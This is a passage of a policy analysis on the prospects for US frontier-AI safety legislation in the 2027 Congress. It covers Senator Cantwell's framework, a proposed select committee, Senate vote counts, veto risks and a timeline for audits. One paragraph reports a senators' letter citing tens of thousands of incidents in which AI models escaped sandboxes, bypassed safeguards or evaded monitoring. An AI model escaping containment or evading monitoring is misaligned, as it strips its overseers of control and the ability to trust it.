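Cruz will soon lose his control over markups. Democrats won the Senate on 3 November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). Counting two independents who sit with them, they will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. They also won at least 260 of the 435 seats in the House. The new majorities take over on 3 January 2027 and will then have the power to issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

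Cantwell is likely to chair the Commerce Committee again, because Senate Democrats normally give the chair to a committee's senior Democrat. The full Senate still has to make the appointment at the start of the new Congress. As chair, she could schedule a markup of her own bill.

When the current Congress ends in early January, any bill that hasn't become law will expire, including the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the bill Cantwell co-sponsored to put CAISI into law. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but earlier committee votes won't count.

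Little seems to have changed in the closing weeks of 2026. Cruz had said in September that any markup would wait until then, but by early December lawmakers were mostly looking ahead. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) that Democrats wanted to act once they controlled Congress. The White House took the most concrete step, adding deadlines to its voluntary Accord.

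### Turning the principles into a bill

Cantwell has apparently not published any bill text since October. An aide to her committee told Roll Call that she plans to settle open questions, such as enforcement, with other lawmakers, so the text may have to wait until other lawmakers join her.

Cantwell found a Republican partner, Mike Rounds, for a less demanding request. On 13 October, six days after she published the framework, they wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who also chairs the White House task force on AI, and to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, the senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped sandboxes, bypassed safeguards,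 evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. The senators gave no breakdown by severity, so many of these incidents may be trivial.

The letter asked for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. NIST would speed up its work on safety standards, and the administration would make sure CAISI had enough money and technical staff. CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would be able to test advanced models independently for serious national security risks, and qualified outside testers would add to their capacity.

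Much of the letter that Senator Rounds signed comes from Cantwell's framework, but a letter to the executive branch can't stop a company from releasing an unaudited model, and Rounds may not want a law that would. His signature is good evidence that a Republican can support government standards and independent testing, but weak evidence that he would vote to require an audit before release.

The letter could still save time later. If NIST drafted its standards now as voluntary guidance, the Commerce Department would have a text to propose soon after Congress made them compulsory.

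If the framework becomes several bills, as the aide suggested, Cantwell could separate the parts Republicans already support from those they don't. One bill could make CAISI permanent, fund it and open the national laboratories to model testing. Another could contain the binding standards and audits. Congress might then pass the first and lose interest in the second. But the second would achieve little without a competent agency to carry it out, so the first is worth passing early if it provides substantial funding.

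### A select committee on AI

Democrats have not decided which committee should lead. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to be majority leader. He asked for a "day-one plan" for AI regulation and suggested a select committee on AI, a panel the Senate creates for a particular subject. The next day the Associated Press, in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly.

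In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján and Hickenlooper both sit on the Commerce Committee, and Hickenlooper co-sponsored the CAISI bill with Cantwell, so the select committee proposal is probably not an attempt to push her aside.

A Senate AI committee could affect the progress of Cantwell's bill, depending on the committee's powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can approve bills and send them to the full Senate. Its Special Committee on Aging can hold hearings and publish reports, but it can't handle legislation. An AI committee limited to hearings and reports would leave the bill with the Commerce Committee and perhaps give it useful publicity. One that could approve bills might take over Cantwell's bill or review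 it after Commerce had finished, which would add another round of negotiations.

The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote in its letter that the new panel would "complement the work of our other relevant committees". That suggests the weaker version, although the office also asked for "power and resources" without saying which powers.

Schumer has tried a separate process for AI before. In May 2023, while he was majority leader, he met Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, to discuss writing a comprehensive AI bill (Axios, *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation*, 2023). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticizes him for then doing much of the Senate's work on AI in private. A year after the meeting, the group published a roadmap that proposed no specific legislation and left the bills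 to the committees (The Washington Times, 2024).

A select committee could cause a similar delay. The Senate would have to pass a resolution to create it, which opponents could hold up, and then appoint members and hire staff. It would be most useful for subjects that several committees share, such as AI's effects on jobs, energy and war. It would be less useful for safety standards, because the Commerce Committee already oversees NIST and has worked on the subject for years.

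### Sixty votes in the Senate

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If all 56 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, Cantwell would need four Republican votes. She would need one more for each caucus member who voted no.

Democrats are unlikely to abolish this rule soon. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Van Hollen had advocated changing how it works. But Schumer beat him for majority leader by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December, according to *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (ABC News, 2026). Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules keep out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A ban on unaudited models would almost certainly fail that test, though funding for CAISI might pass it.

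Four Republicans have each supported something close to part of Cantwell's plan:

- Rounds signed the letter on standards, testing and auditing.
- Young sponsored the bill on CAISI, but its standards were voluntary.
- Hawley wants compulsory federal testing, but would have the Energy Department run it.
- Thune negotiated over a power to block unsafe models, but based on a general duty of care and not on detailed standards.

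Cantwell would need all four, or others in their place, to accept the same text. Bipartisan support is strongest for a better-funded CAISI, government testing for weapons and cyber risks, and AI that defends against attacks. It weakens once a bill lets officials or auditors hold up a product, and preemption divides the parties further.

Public opinion gives senators a reason to pass something. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But a senator could satisfy nearly all of those people with a much weaker bill than Cantwell's. Hickok and Rotenberg write that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined two subjects, so the result includes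 voters angry about electricity bills as well as voters who feared a rogue model. AI was also rarely the main issue of the campaign, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

Democrats are also divided. By June they were already splitting between compromise and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Hickenlooper would regulate frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026). That fits Cantwell's approach well, but his November letter also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, while she asks only for stricter oversight and incident reports.

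Others want to go further still. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Newsweek reported. On 7 December, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said.

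Sanders and Slotkin would probably vote for mandatory audits if nothing stronger were available. But if they insisted on adding a pause in AI development, Cantwell would probably lose the Republicans she needs. She might also lose some of the new Democrats. Many of them are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). They may not want to explain a pause to voters at home.

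Schumer also controls what reaches the Senate floor. Cantwell got an AI bill through her committee in 2024, but it never became law. After his reelection as leader, Schumer emphasized "real economic change", so AI safety legislation will have to compete for floor time with bills on the cost of living.

### The House and the president

The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, so Democrats there won't need Republican votes, but they will have difficulty choosing a text. The FRONTIER Act is the obvious starting point, but it doesn't require an audit before release. Roll Call reported that a leading House Democrat undercut the earlier bipartisan draft in June. House Democrats could pass something stricter, but both chambers must approve the same wording, so the House would eventually have to accept a version that can get 60 votes in the Senate.

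President Trump would then have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to do that. Abolishing the 60-vote rule would let Cantwell pass a bill without any Republican senators, but it would not help her much while Trump is president because he could veto the bill.

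Trump would likely veto a bill that contains Cantwell's full plan and has little Republican support. He prefers voluntary agreements, and his administration doesn't want a new rulemaking body for AI.

None of this rules out a compromise. The Commerce Department already exists, so giving it the job would arguably respect the letter of that last demand. The administration has already restricted models when it was worried about them. In May 2025 Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Klobuchar led that bill in the Senate, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Trump will evidently accept mandatory rules for technology companies when his own party wants them, although complying with that law costs the industry far less than delaying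 a frontier model would.

His attitude to Schumer is less clear. In late November he wrote that working with Schumer would be "very hard", but after the leadership vote he said Schumer "deserves it", ABC News reported. Cruz's support would probably matter more than either remark.

Congress could also attach the standards to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. That would make a presidential signature more likely but not certain. Trump vetoed the 2020 bill that December, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him.

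### When could a standard take effect?

The dates below are estimates for two cases. In the fast case, everyone cooperates and the Commerce Department gets the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow for each of its main rules. In the slower case, the standards pass with the defense bill at the end of 2027, the rule takes 18 months, and approving auditors takes six months. Both cases allow 90 days for the first audits.

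| Step | Main obstacle | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill introduced | Covered models, auditors and penalties are undefined | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| Committee markup | Disputes over state law and a possible select committee | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| Senate passage | At least four Republican votes | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| House passage | Agreement on the Senate's text | July 2027 | December 2027 |
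| President signs | Preference for voluntary agreements | 1 August 2027 | Mid-December 2027 |
| Final standards | NIST's capacity and public comments | Late January 2028 | June 2029 |
| First auditors approved | Few qualified people | Late April 2028 | December 2029 |
| First audits finished | Queues and disputed results | Late July 2028 | March 2030 |

The release ban could legally begin in late April 2028 in the fast case. But no developer could have passed an audit by then, so every covered model would have to wait about three months. The earliest sensible date is therefore late July 2028, though 2030 seems more realistic. A court could delay the ban by a year or more by suspending the rule during a lawsuit.

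Some duties could start much sooner. Congress could require developers to start reporting serious incidents within 90 days of enactment, which would be the end of October 2027 in the fast case. It could also let NIST finish the cyberattack standard first instead of delaying every standard until the tests for loss of control were ready.

Delay is risky because a new president takes office in January 2029, and in the slower case that president's officials would write the final standards. Even a rule the Commerce Department finished in autumn 2028 could be repealed, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress overturn recent rules by simple majorities, with the president's signature.

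The fast case has a different problem, because it relies on Trump's Commerce Department to write strict rules that the White House may not want. According to Hendrix and Jackson, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the incoming House speaker, has already promised an investigation of the department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over what Jeffries calls "corrupt abuse of power". Democrats may hesitate to give the same officials a say over which AI models reach the public.

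A deadline in the law would help only if missing it had consequences. In 1984, Congress doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate hazardous waste on time, so it wrote a ban on burying untreated waste that would take effect automatically if the agency missed its deadlines. This gave the industry a reason to want the rules finished. An AI law could likewise forbid the release of new covered models if the standards were late. Developers would then lobby the Commerce Department to hurry, but they would also lobby Congress to remove the clause.
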